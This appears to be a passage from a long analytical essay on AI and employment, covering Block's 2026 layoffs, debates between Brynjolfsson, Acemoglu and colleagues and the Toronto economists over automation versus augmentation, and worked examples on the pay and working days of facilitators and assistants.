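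Removing middle managers cannot account for a cut of more than 4,000 jobs. With eight reports per manager, a company of 10,000 has 1,250 managers. With three, the low end of Dorsey and Botha's range, it has about 3,300 managers at all levels. The cut must therefore have reached many people who managed nobody. Some of them may have been project managers or assistants, who also coordinate work. But the essay did not discuss the job cuts, and its argument explains at most part of them.

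In July Block released Buzz, a workspace that combines chat channels, code storage and automated workflows. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, join Buzz as members. PYMNTS's *Dorsey’s Block Turns AI Agents Into Real Employees* (2026) reports that each agent has its own account and permissions, and can post messages, review code and start routine tasks. Dorsey said Block built Buzz to depend less on Slack and GitHub. A workspace like this would generate the records that a company world model needs, but its release does not show that such a model now does the work of Block's former managers.

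AI agents also need managing. Amrita Ahuja, Block's finance chief, expects companies to put agents on their organisation charts and employees to train and deploy them (Rogelberg, 2026, *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending*). She said that agents need context and an understanding of their goals, which may change. This is coordination work, and it could become one of the new tasks that Acemoglu and Restrepo's model allows for. But it would fall to the engineers and specialists who stay, so it offers little to a project manager who has already left.

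Dorsey said in August that Block was developing and shipping products faster with nearly half its staff gone, as Adams (2026) reported in *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*. Block's adjusted operating income for the third quarter rose to $923 million from $480 million a year earlier, according to Shaju and Srivastava (2026) in *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*. Gross profit rose 22 per cent to about $3.2 billion.

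Most of that improvement came from lending. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the rise in operating income almost entirely to Cash App's consumer loans, which grew 40 per cent to $19 billion. A rough calculation from the published figures supports this. Gross profit rose by about $580 million and losses on loans and other receivables rose by about $240 million. The difference, $340 million, accounts for most of the $443 million increase in operating income. Lower spending on everything else, including staff, would account for the remaining $100 million or so, less than a quarter of the total.

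Product development spending fell 11 per cent from a year earlier, to $636 million, according to 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Headcount fell much more steeply. The job cuts may have been mainly in other departments, or the company may have spent some of the savings on AI tools and higher pay for those who stayed.

On 4 November Block told an undisclosed number of employees that it was cutting more jobs, including theirs, according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, which relays reporting by Business Insider. The internal notice covered customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content. It mentioned "better tools to handle routine tasks" but not AI by name, and Block declined to comment. In February Dorsey had said he was making one large cut because repeated rounds are "destructive to morale, to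 focus, and to the trust" of customers and shareholders. The November cuts could mean that the tools kept improving, or that Block misjudged in February how many people it needed.

Some other companies found that they had cut too many jobs. Bussewitz (2026), in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants*, reports that Klarna, a payments firm, resumed recruiting human customer service staff after its chief executive admitted that it had relied too heavily on a chatbot. Ford hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after AI tools for quality control fell short. Nobody knows how common such reversals are. Stan (2026), in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced, and paying them less*, reports that the research firm Forrester found that 55 per cent of employers regretted cutting jobs for AI, and that it expects half of those layoffs to be quietly reversed,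 abroad or at lower pay. These reversals suggest that some employers cut jobs because of what they expected AI to do, before they had seen it do the work.

### Whether AI was the reason

Critics of Block's account think the company used AI to explain cuts it had other reasons to make. One argument, reported by Payments Dive, is that Block was correcting for over-expansion during the COVID-19 pandemic. The company's history gives this some support. It had 13,000 employees in late 2023, when Dorsey wrote that the company's growth had "far outpaced the growth of our business and revenue". Block cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and another 931 in March 2025, according to Baller Alert. In early February 2026, less than three weeks before the AI announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that up to a tenth of the staff were at risk in annual performance reviews. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block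 Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) notes that Block's share price had lagged during the restructuring.

Dorsey replies that Block was not in trouble and that its business was strong, and gross profit did rise 24 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. But a company that hired too fast during a boom can still be profitable when it cuts the excess jobs, so Block's profits do not rule out overhiring.

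Over-hiring does not explain everything either. Block had been trimming its staff for two years, about a thousand jobs at a time, and then cut four times as many at once. The larger cut may reflect a change in the tools, or in what Block's leaders thought investors would welcome. Block's shares rose more than 24 per cent in after-hours trading on the news, according to The HR Digest (2026), and when investors reward AI layoffs, executives have a reason to attribute their layoffs to AI.

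Fortune (2026) reported in April that Dorsey also told a podcast he did not want to make the cuts later "with our backs against a wall", and added, "I want to be ahead of it". On this account, Block cut jobs partly because of what it expected AI to do. AI would still be a cause of the job losses, but the cuts would be weak evidence that AI could already do the work.

Company statements about "AI-related layoffs" are hard to interpret because the phrase covers several things. Bussewitz notes that it includes jobs that companies cut to free up money for AI, so a coordinator may lose a job even if no AI system has taken over any of their tasks. Monday.com, which makes project management software, announced in 2026 that it would cut more than 600 jobs, a fifth of its workforce, and cited an "AI-driven growth strategy". However, one of its chief executives wrote that the company had not made the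 decision "to reduce costs or replace people with AI", according to McEachran (2026), in *Why IT leaders need to be involved in layoff decision-making*. "AI washing" means blaming AI for layoffs that have other causes.

Block most likely cut the 4,000 jobs because it had more staff than it needed, its AI tools had become useful enough to make a deep cut look feasible, and its chief executive believed the tools would soon do much more. Block has published nothing that shows how many jobs it cut for each reason, or how many of them consisted mainly of coordination.

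Block's experience shows that a large financial company can lose over 40 per cent of its workforce and still be growing two quarters later, which many managers would have doubted. It doesn't show how Block would have done if it had kept its managers, and two quarters is a short time. Customers keep borrowing through products that former employees built, while the effects of poor coordination, such as two teams building the same thing or a fraud problem that nobody is responsible for, can take a year or more to appear in the accounts.

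Block is also close to an ideal case for the theory. Its staff leave written records of nearly everything, and its payment data show both the buyer's and the seller's side of millions of transactions. At a hospital or a building firm, people do much of their coordinating by talking, so there would be far fewer records from which to build a model of the company. Dorsey and Botha expect little for companies that lack a deep understanding of something difficult. For those, they write, AI is "just a cost optimization story" in which the company cuts staff, improves its margins for a few quarters and is eventually absorbed by a smarter competitor.

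## The view that AI should be built to extend workers

Dorsey and Botha want AI to do what managers do. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that copying people is a poor goal for AI even when it succeeds. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its answers from a person's. The better a machine imitates workers, the more easily an employer can replace them with it. Economists call such a machine a substitute. A complement, such as a bulldozer, does something that people cannot do alone, which makes their time worth more to an employer.

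Substitutes also weaken workers' bargaining power. According to the theory of contracts that Brynjolfsson draws on, anyone who controls something a business needs can demand a share of the income and a say in decisions. Useful knowledge was once mostly in people's heads, where no employer could take it from them. Once it is in digital form, a company can own, copy and sell it. Dorsey and Botha's company world model would digitize knowledge that partly makes middle managers valuable to a firm, such as which team is stuck and why.

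Facilitators' know-how is becoming easier to copy too. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* compared an AI facilitator that followed expert instructions with one that had learned its own rules. In live groups, the self-taught version did as well on every objective measure of the task, and participants felt just as heard and reported less friction. So refusing to share her methods with a software company may do very little to protect a facilitator from being copied.

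In "The Turing Trap", Brynjolfsson accepts that a fully automated economy could still share its income widely. The trap is that people whose work nobody needs would depend on whoever controls the machines, and would have little to bargain with if those owners decided to keep the money.

He also thinks that imitation creates less wealth. Suppose Daedalus had built machines 3,500 years ago that did all the work of the ancient Greeks, such as herding sheep, making pots and burning incense for the sick. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, but they would have been much poorer and less healthy than people are now, because most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services. Similarly, software that perfectly ran every meeting a company held in 1995 would save many hours, but the company would still be holding the same meetings. The thought experiment is convincing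 about the value of new goods and services, but it doesn't show that people will be the ones to create them. The argument would be weaker if machines could also invent.

### Five kinds of technology

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) defines pro-worker technologies, including AI, as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Expertise earns a high wage only if somebody needs it and few people have it. American school crossing guards typically earn about $40,000 a year and air traffic controllers about $145,000. Both prevent collisions, but almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard within three days, while air traffic control takes years of training.

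The framework has five categories, which most real technologies combine:

| Category | What the technology does | Example | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Makes workers more effective at tasks they already do | An electric cable stripper in place of a hand tool | Depends |
| Capital-augmenting | Makes machines better, cheaper or faster at what they already do | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Depends |
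| Automating | Moves a task from workers to machines | A robot that installs cables | No |
| Expertise-levelling | Lets less expert workers do a task that used to need other people's expertise | A device that reads blood oxygen without a blood sample or a laboratory | Depends |
| New task-creating | Creates work that needs new expertise | Fibre-optic networks, which electricians must learn to plan and install | Yes |

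"Augmentation" in the ordinary sense covers three of these: labour-augmenting, expertise-levelling and new task-creating technologies. So knowing that a tool augments workers is not enough to tell whether they will earn more.

Whether labour-augmenting tools raise workers' pay depends on how far their fees fall. A facilitator might run 60 workshops a year at $3,000 each and take in $180,000. Software that drafts her reports lets her run 80, but her competitors buy it too, so fees fall. If they fall by a tenth, to $2,700, she takes in $216,000. If they fall by a third, to $2,000, she takes in $160,000, which is less than before, for running 20 more workshops. Fees fall less when the price elasticity of demand is high, because clients then book many more workshops as they get cheaper. The effect of capital-augmenting tools on pay is similarly uncertain.

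Automation can lower pay by reducing the number of people an employer needs for a task and by lowering the market value of their expertise. Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the difference with Hollywood screenwriters, who welcomed word processors but went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Word processors saved them typing, while AI threatened the storytelling skill that studios pay them for.

New tasks, by contrast, increase demand for labour and for expertise that hardly anyone has yet, so no established group of experts loses out. New tasks are also common. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 worked in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940.

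Even so, Acemoglu and colleagues give two reasons to be cautious about the phrase "unambiguously pro-worker". First, new jobs may pay little. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, but they paid little because people could learn the work quickly. Second, new tasks may go to different people from those who lost the old ones. After 1980, automation displaced a disproportionate amount of production, clerical and administrative work, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial and often required more education. An assistant who loses her minute-taking to software may not qualify for the new job the software creates. The economist Joshua Gans has a more basic objection, that the paper doesn't make clear what pro-worker AI is.

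### Three tools for an aircraft mechanic

To show how much depends on design, Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics. These mechanics need special training and federal certification. The United States had 161,000 of them in 2024, with median pay of $79,000.

The first tool, the Automator, uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to guide an uncertified worker through each inspection and repair. Its makers promise that "any kid with a screwdriver" can do the job. Airlines would then have no reason to pay for a certified mechanic's knowledge, so wages would fall even if they hired more people.

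The Assistant is for trained mechanics, who upload photographs, measurements and notes. It asks questions, recommends tests and repairs, and fills in the regulatory paperwork. This lets mechanics take on rare faults they could not have diagnosed before. But the Assistant is also partly an expertise-levelling tool, because it lets junior mechanics do work that airlines used to give only to senior ones, who now face more competition.

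Liftoff, the third tool, trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft and supports them on the job. Hardly anyone does this work yet, so the newcomers take nothing from established workers. Acemoglu and colleagues call it unequivocally pro-worker but suggest that such technologies may be relatively rare.

All three could run on the same AI model. They differ in who can do the work afterwards and in how many people could already do it. The example is invented, and its wage effects are deductions. Schneider Electric has a real tool, much like the Assistant, that reportedly halved the time its engineers spend on maintenance reports, but there are no data on how it affected their pay.

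### The five categories in facilitation

The following applications to facilitation are illustrations and do not come from the paper. The paper does suggest, however, that a tool its authors are developing for teachers could be adapted for coaches, managers and team leaders.

A labour-augmenting tool might sort sticky notes into themes while a facilitator runs a brainstorm. Participants in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* readily used a feature like this. One participant liked the idea of "removing the need for a coordinator to manually attach post-its". That would augment a facilitator who used to attach them herself, but automate the work of a coordinator whose job it was. A capital-augmenting improvement would be a better speech model that lets an existing AI note-taker follow two people talking at once. An automating technology would be an AI host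 that runs the annual retreat instead of a hired facilitator.

An expertise-levelling tool might listen to a meeting and privately tell a project manager when to bring in a quiet colleague or close a topic. Training software could also level expertise. In *FaciliTrain*, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a system in which learners speak as the facilitator of a simulated group, practise techniques such as inviting people in and linking their points, and get feedback from AI. They want to spread the skill because each person who learns it can help a community. In a pilot, six people who received AI feedback used the techniques about as accurately as six who practised without it, and neither group reported a significant gain in skill, but the pilot was too small to show whether the feedback works. If it does, more people will be able to facilitate, which is good for communities but makes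 the skill less scarce.

New tasks are harder to find. In *The Empty Chair* (2025), AI speaks for people whose perspectives are missing from a policy discussion, and human facilitators introduce the tool and guide its use. A facilitator might have to decide who is missing and deal with the unease of hearing a machine speak for them. The four facilitators in the study liked the tool and found it very easy to use. One said it helped delegates explore perspectives "that they totally missed". Ease of use helps adoption, but facilitators will not be able to charge much for a task that anyone can learn quickly. One facilitator also described role-play as "really normal", so the tool may not have created a new task.

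### How an assistant can lower a facilitator's pay

A tool that coaches project managers could halve what a professional facilitator earns and still do well on most measures its maker is likely to publish, such as whether meetings improve, whether managers like it, and whether a person is still in charge.

Suppose a strategy day is worth $3,000 to a company if a professional facilitator runs it and $1,000 if the company's own project manager does. The manager's time costs $500, so the company gains $500 by using her. It would therefore pay a professional up to $2,500, and a fee of $2,000 is acceptable. Now suppose an AI assistant raises the value of the day she runs to $2,400. Ignoring the price of the software, the company gains $1,900 by using her, so it would pay a professional at most $1,100. The professional can no longer charge $2,000, despite being as good as before and still better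 than the manager.

Autor and Thompson (2025) describe in *Beyond Job Displacement* how automating an occupation's most complex tasks lets more people do the remaining work, which tends to lower wages even though productivity rises. If software takes over only the simple tasks, the remaining work can be open to fewer people and wages can rise. For example, a facilitator's job becomes harder to enter when software handles the invoices and room bookings. Acemoglu and colleagues note that the jobs left after this kind of automation are typically more specialised and better paid, but also fewer.

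Taxi driving is an example of the first kind. Ride-hailing apps removed the need to know a city's streets, and many more people became drivers. Average earnings of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs fell from 67 per cent of the economy-wide average in 2000 to 55 per cent in 2018, and Acemoglu and colleagues think the apps are the likely explanation. The averages include the newcomers, so they do not measure how much any one experienced driver lost. Many newcomers presumably took the work because it made them better off. A project manager who learns to run a good workshop with AI might gain in the same way.

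Skilled facilitators could respond by moving to harder work, as doctors can when technicians take over simple tests. They could leave ordinary strategy days to project managers and specialise in boards whose members no longer speak to each other, but this works only if enough such clients will pay.

Workers' impressions of a tool are a poor guide to these effects. *Augmenting Coaching with GenAI* (2025) finds that coaches who used generative AI mostly saw it as augmenting their work, and suggests that fears of automation in coaching may be overstated. But it is much easier for a coach to judge whether a tool helps with today's client than to predict what clients will pay once every novice has it. The coaches often wanted future tools that could mimic emotions and interpersonal nuance, which are among the hardest parts of their job for a novice to learn.

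### Wages, power, quality and the worth of work

Whether augmentation raises wages is an empirical question. Labour's share of value added in American manufacturing fell from 74 per cent in 1981 to 46 per cent in 2016, and Acemoglu and colleagues link the decline to automation. But labour receives a larger share of national income in rich countries, which have automated more, than in poor ones. In 2020 its share was 60.5 per cent in Northern America and 43.4 per cent in Northern Africa. Acemoglu and colleagues explain this difference mainly by the creation of new tasks for workers.

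The economist Tyler Cowen challenged this account in Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026). Cowen thinks automation created the link between mass production and shared prosperity, and cited a study of France that found no harm to labour's share. Acemoglu replied that studies of firms and industries clearly show the share falling, although wages can still rise. He said he is not against automation but worries about periods when it outpaces the creation of new tasks. Both could be right, since labour can lose share in the firms that automate and regain it elsewhere. The evidence is a good reason to want new tasks, but a much weaker reason to want every tool called augmentation.

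The argument from bargaining power mixes facts and values. Researchers can study whether workers lose influence when a company stores their knowledge in software. How much this matters depends partly on whether one thinks power should be widely spread, and partly on whether one trusts governments to compensate the losers. Brynjolfsson is doubtful about compensation because of what happened with free trade. Economists recommended opening markets and compensating the people who were hurt, but the winners gained power and did not share their gains.

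The quality argument is that people and AI do better work together. Autor and Manyika (2025) point out in *A Better Way to Think About AI* that an automatic tool has to work almost flawlessly, but a tool that helps an expert can be useful despite its mistakes. Automation that works most of the time can also erode the skills people need when it fails. In 2009, the autopilot of an Air France jet switched itself off when its speed sensors froze, and the startled pilots, who had little recent practice at flying by hand, stalled a plane that was working properly. A facilitator could face a milder version of this problem if AI ran every calm meeting and she took over only when people started shouting.

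Keeping a person involved does not guarantee better results, though. Autor and Manyika describe an experiment in which radiologists gained nothing on average from an AI tool that outperformed two-thirds of them, because they did not know when to trust it. In another study, of 2,133 medical cases, doctors who reviewed AI suggestions were right about 85 per cent more often than doctors alone and 15 to 20 per cent more often than AI alone. The broader evidence is less encouraging. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* (2026), a review of research on chess, separates two standards:

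**Augmentation: person with AI > person alone**

**Synergy: person with AI > the better of person alone and AI alone**

A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI improved people's performance on average, but that people and AI together did not on average beat the better of the two alone. If a facilitator scores 60, an AI system 80 and the two together 75, the AI has augmented the facilitator, but a client who cares only about the result should use the AI alone. The argument that augmentation produces better results therefore gets weaker as AI improves, unless designers get better at combining people and AI. In August 2025 Autor and Manyika thought AI would probably not be ready for full automation for most of the next decade. In July 2026 Acemoglu said on Conversations with Tyler that models had advanced faster than he had expected, though useful applications had been slow to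 follow.

Brynjolfsson wanted benchmarks that reward AI for doing what people cannot do alone. *UpBench* (2025) describes a later proposal by Haupt and Brynjolfsson for "centaur evaluations", which test people and AI on tasks they solve together. For facilitation, researchers would need to compare a facilitator alone, AI alone and a facilitator with AI, using similar groups and the same task.

The last reason is that work is worth having for its own sake. This rests mostly on values, and the main texts say little about it. Acemoglu and colleagues state in a note that they are speaking only of market value, "not of intrinsic, spiritual, or ethical value". They cite research linking job loss to early deaths, family breakdown and drug abuse, but those are harms of losing work, and a society might prevent some of them in other ways. Brynjolfsson appeals to the moral duty to treat people as ends,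 and concludes that everyone should share in the gains from automation, which a government could arrange by sending cheques. Someone who thinks that bringing a divided team to agreement is a good way to spend a working life needs a further argument that wage data could not settle.

Researchers can at least ask which tasks people want to keep. Participants in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* wanted to stay in control of the AI, but were glad to hand over the stages they found boring. However, they did not earn their living from those stages, whereas an administrative assistant may spend most of their paid hours on boring tasks.

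## The view that the distinction does not predict who loses work

Brynjolfsson wants developers to stop building systems that imitate people, because he assumes that imitation is what puts people out of work. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), three economists at the University of Toronto, doubt that assumption. In *Do we want less automation?*, they argue that a system that copies one worker's rare skill can open the work to many people who lacked it, and that a system that does what no human could may still eliminate jobs. They write that "automation of some tasks can lead to augmentation of labor elsewhere".

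### When software copies a rare skill

The first example in *The Turing Transformation* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023) is ride-hailing. London taxi drivers study for years to pass an exam on the city's streets, which anyone with a phone can now navigate for free. According to the paper, the United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and more than ten times as many people now drive for Uber alone.

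They set out the argument in a small model. A finished piece of work takes two tasks, one that needs a scarce skill and one that anybody can do. Without AI, firms hire only skilled workers, who do both tasks, because splitting the work between two people wastes too much. Once AI does the skilled task, firms can hire anyone for the other. If employers compete for workers, the most each worker can then earn is:

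**Pay per worker = 2 × (1 − β) × (1 − c)**

The formula has a 2 because workers who used to split the day between two tasks now spend all of it on one. β is the share of output lost because nobody does both tasks any more, and c is the cost of the AI as a share of output. Pay is in units of what a skilled worker used to produce in a day.

Suppose the skilled worker produced $1,000 of value a day and was paid all of it, while two unskilled workers each earned $600 a day elsewhere. If β is 40 per cent and c is 30 per cent, all three can earn $840 a day with the AI. The skilled worker loses $160 a day, the other two gain $240 each, and total pay rises from $2,200 to $2,520. Agrawal and colleagues call this a "Turing Transformation", in answer to Brynjolfsson's "Turing Trap". If there are no unskilled workers to bring in, the trap reappears because the AI only lowers the skilled worker's pay.

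The result also depends on how much the seller of the AI can charge. If the seller can charge half of output instead of 30 per cent, each worker earns $600 a day, so the skilled worker loses $400 a day and no worker gains. Agrawal and colleagues accept that the owners of AI might capture the gains in this way, and claim only to have shown that their account is plausible.

They find some support for it in a call centre where AI suggested replies to customers for support staff to use. The software imitated good agents, so by Brynjolfsson's standard it was the wrong kind of AI. Yet the newest and least productive staff improved substantially, while the best gained little if anything. These gains were in productivity, and they do not show what happened to the staff's pay.

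Project managers who can run a strategy day with AI's help are like the two unskilled workers, and professional facilitators are like the skilled one. In Charter's *A hidden upside of AI automation*, Gans acknowledges that software can wipe out the premium for a particular skill, as it did for taxi drivers, but he thinks most highly skilled people have other skills to fall back on.

The argument is much weaker for administrative assistants. Automating a task opens a job to newcomers only if the task was keeping them out, and few people were kept out of office work because they could not take minutes. Software that takes minutes therefore reduces assistants' hours while opening the job to hardly anyone new.

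Agrawal and colleagues also argue that augmentation can hurt workers. Computers and the internet mostly did things that people could not do, but they raised the earnings of educated workers and displaced people in bookkeeping and clerical work. This history is weaker evidence than the taxi example, because many economists would call computerising clerical work automation. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that such technologies are hard to classify. But if economists still disagree about the label decades later, developers can hardly use it to decide what to build.

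### The dispute over "pro-worker AI"

In a newsletter post about Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson's paper, Gans finds a paradox in their definition of pro-worker AI. The definition requires a tool to raise the value of expertise, but a tool that expands what many workers can do makes the ability less scarce, which tends to lower that value.

Gans compares tools that level expertise to schools. When few people could read and write, those who could did very well, and mass education ended their advantage. Yet nobody concludes that universal education was bad for workers. He thinks economists are poor at predicting what a given technology will do to workers, and should begin by asking what the market fails to price, as they did with pollution.

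*Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026), published by ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours faster adoption of technology, objects to the paper on broader grounds. It argues that people should judge a technology by its effect on society, not only by its effect on a single firm or worker.

Much of this does not contradict Acemoglu and colleagues. They class expertise-levelling tools as ambiguous and state that a technology can fail their test and still be socially desirable. They also agree with the Toronto economists that ride-hailing was good for the new drivers, but decline to call it pro-worker because it turned the old drivers' expertise into a commodity. The disagreement is mostly about which technologies to call pro-worker, which matters if governments are going to subsidise technologies with that label.

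The comparison with schools is harder to answer. One possible reply is that a person who learns to read keeps the skill and can take it to any employer, while a project manager who can run a workshop only with a particular AI assistant loses that ability when the subscription ends. Training software would then be more like a school than an assistant that gives prompts during the workshop, because the learner keeps the skill.

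Acemoglu and colleagues identify a market failure of the kind Gans asks for. Some workers earn more than they could elsewhere, and managers can gain by replacing them even if the replacement is wasteful. Suppose a firm pays $100,000 to a coordinator who could earn $70,000 in another job. Software costing $75,000 could replace the coordinator, but its slightly worse work would lose the firm $10,000. The firm would still gain $15,000 by switching. But the coordinator would lose $30,000, leaving the two together $15,000 worse off. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks where workers earn such premiums.

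This is a good reason to be suspicious of some automation, but less clearly a reason to promote a category called pro-worker AI. Acemoglu and colleagues have only anecdotal evidence that developers are neglecting such AI. Gans is more convincing about the definition, but Acemoglu and colleagues have the stronger argument about whether a market left alone will automate the right things.

### A test with payroll data

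In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) find that jobs in which people mostly hand tasks to AI fare worse than jobs in which they mostly work alongside it, which is evidence against this view. They use payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month, up to June 2026. They sort occupations using Anthropic's classification of requests to its model Claude, which separates those that substitute for a worker's labour from those that complement it.

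Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI is 19 per cent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. The declines are concentrated in occupations where AI use mostly substitutes for people, while employment is flat or rising where use is mostly complementary, especially for experienced workers. The researchers describe these patterns without claiming that AI caused them. The gap shrinks when they control for education, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT.

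This is the best evidence against the Toronto economists, and it means that the distinction carries some information about whole occupations. The distinction is less useful for judging a particular tool, because the data record how people in an occupation use AI once they have it, which a developer cannot know in advance. The data also would not show when AI use in one occupation causes people in another to lose work. If project managers use AI to assist them and then stop hiring facilitators, the project managers' use counts as complementary even though facilitators have lost work.

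Many jobs also involve both automation and augmentation. Burning Glass Institute's *Beyond the Binary*, an analysis of millions of American job postings, finds that the jobs with the most automation also have the most augmentation, and gives project managers as an example. The distinction works better for individual skills. Employers' demand was 16 per cent more likely to fall for skills exposed to automation than for other skills, and 7 per cent more likely to rise for skills exposed to augmentation. Project managers have skills of both kinds, so these figures do not show whether employers will want more or fewer of them.

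### Choosing how much to automate

A group of researchers centred on MIT drops the either-or choice altogether. In the model of Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, a firm picks a degree of automation anywhere between none and full, and looks for the cheapest:

**Total cost = labour cost without AI × (1 − δr) + cost of the AI**

δ is the share of the task that AI could in principle do, and r is the proportion of that part which it actually takes over. A more accurate system raises r but costs more, and the cost climbs steeply near perfection, because each further gain in accuracy takes disproportionately more data and computing power. Firms therefore often stop partway. In radiology, for example, AI might separate normal scans from abnormal ones and leave the difficult diagnoses to doctors.

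Suppose a firm pays an assistant $30 for the time it takes to write the minutes of a meeting, and AI could in principle do all of this work. One tool costs $5 per meeting and saves 70 per cent of the assistant's time, so the total cost is $9 for labour plus $5 for the tool, or $14. A nearly perfect system that needs no checking costs $25 per meeting. The firm chooses the cheaper tool and keeps the assistant involved. If the price of the better system falls to $10, the firm switches to full automation.

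Li and colleagues tested the model on computer vision, where there are good data on what accuracy costs. They estimate that a typical firm would find it worthwhile to automate work accounting for only about 11 per cent of the pay for tasks AI vision could do, mostly through partial automation. When one provider can spread the development cost over many firms, far more becomes worth automating, and the systems take over most of each task. Providers of meeting software already spread their costs this way, so the 11 per cent estimate is probably a poor guide to how much work that software could automate.

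They conclude that partial automation will often be permanent, and that this helps explain why AI tends to augment labour rather than displace it. The conclusion does not follow from the model, which holds the amount of work fixed. If the number of meetings stays the same, an assistant who collaborates with the $5 tool loses 70 per cent of her minute-taking hours. Whether new work replaces those hours depends on how much more customers want once it is cheaper, which the model leaves out.

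### Three facilitator days become one

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in May 2026 that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 per cent. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, points out that fewer people might do the remaining work. The outcome depends partly on the price elasticity of demand.

Suppose a facilitator spends three days on a strategy workshop, with one day each for preparing it, running it and writing it up. The client pays $2,000 a day, or $6,000 in total. AI then takes over the preparation and the write-up. A person still runs every workshop, so the vendor could honestly advertise the software as augmentation. If the client receives the whole saving, the price falls to $2,000.

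With a constant elasticity e, cutting the price to a third multiplies the number of workshops by 3ᵉ. Each workshop takes a third as many days as before, so:

**New facilitator days ÷ old facilitator days = 3ᵉ ÷ 3 = 3ᵉ⁻¹**

For a market that used to buy 100 workshops, and so 300 facilitator days, the results are:

| Elasticity | Workshops | Facilitator days | Change in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | −67% |
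| 0.5 | 173 | 173 | −42% |
| 1 | 300 | 300 | None |
| 1.5 | 520 | 520 | +73% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, clients hold far more workshops, each led by a human facilitator, but facilitators still lose more than two-fifths of their paid days.

The calculation assumes that the software is free, the workshops are as good as before, and the day rate stays at $2,000. Facilitators short of work would probably cut their rates, which would preserve some days of work but lower their pay. Gans notes that automation can also improve a service, because people can give more attention to the tasks they keep. Better workshops would attract more clients at any given price.

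Clients may not get the whole saving, either. If they get half, the price falls to $4,000, and even at an elasticity of 1.5, facilitator days drop from 300 to 184. Keeping the total at 300 days would take an elasticity of about 2.7. If facilitators keep the whole saving, clients still buy 100 workshops. Facilitator days then fall by two-thirds, but the facilitators who still have work earn $6,000 a day.

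The person who loses days of work may also be someone other than the facilitator. Suppose a junior colleague used to do the preparation and the write-up. The senior facilitator now does both with AI, sells the same number of workshops and sees AI as augmenting their work, while the junior has no work. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, reaches a similar result in theory: protecting the set of tasks that makes up a top job can preserve that job while eliminating the less expert job that used to include the automated task.

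By contrast, an AI host in meetings that never had a facilitator is full automation, yet it takes no paid days from professionals. Someone judging by the labels would have expected the workshop software to be safer.

### How clients might respond to a lower price

Economists do not appear to have estimated the elasticity of demand for facilitation. The best historical evidence comes from manufacturing. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen 2019) examines two centuries of data on the American textile, steel and car industries. For a century or more, jobs grew along with productivity because demand was highly elastic, and lower prices attracted many new buyers. Once people had most of what they wanted, further gains in productivity cut jobs.

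According to a summary of Bessen's estimates on the website Empirical Economics of AI, the elasticity fell from 2.13 to 0.02 for textiles, from 3.49 to 0.16 for steel and from 6.77 to 0.15 for cars. The 300 facilitator days in the example would grow to more than 1,000 with the early textile figure and shrink to about 102 with the late one.

Most groups have never paid for facilitation, which makes its market resemble that of the early textile industry. A charity or school that could not pay $6,000 for a workshop might well pay $2,000. But a workshop also takes up a day of its attendees' working time, a cost that buyers of cheap cloth did not face. If twenty employees attend and each one's day costs the company $500, the full cost falls from $16,000 to $12,000, a cut of only a quarter. Even if clients respond to that full cost with an elasticity of 1.5, they book only 154 workshops, and facilitators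 lose almost half their days of work.

New clients will also be able to use an AI host alone, which will cost less than a human facilitator at $2,000. Some of the groups that discover facilitation because AI made it affordable will never hire a person. For the corporate workshops that professionals now depend on, elasticity therefore seems more likely to be below one than above it. This is a guess based on the structure of the costs, and records of what clients book after prices fall could easily show that it is wrong.

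## How well AI systems run meetings

Whether clients will accept an AI host instead of a person depends partly on how well groups perform with AI. Researchers have tested this mostly on strangers who meet once, in a text chat, for five or ten minutes. Participants generally like the AI facilitators, but only some of the facilitators have improved the group's decisions.

### The hidden-profile task

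Two of the main experiments use a hidden-profile task, which psychologists have used since the 1980s to study how groups share information. A group has to choose the best of several options. Researchers split the facts among its members so that the best option becomes clear only when people pool what they know.

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues asked groups of three to choose between candidates for a professorship. Each candidate had a rating of average, good or exceptional on ten criteria, such as teaching and funding, and the best candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings. Everyone could see the ratings on four criteria. Each member also had the ratings on two more that nobody else could see. Counting only exceptional ratings, the members started with this:

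| Who is looking | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C | Apparent best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | A |
| Member 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | B |
| Member 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | C |
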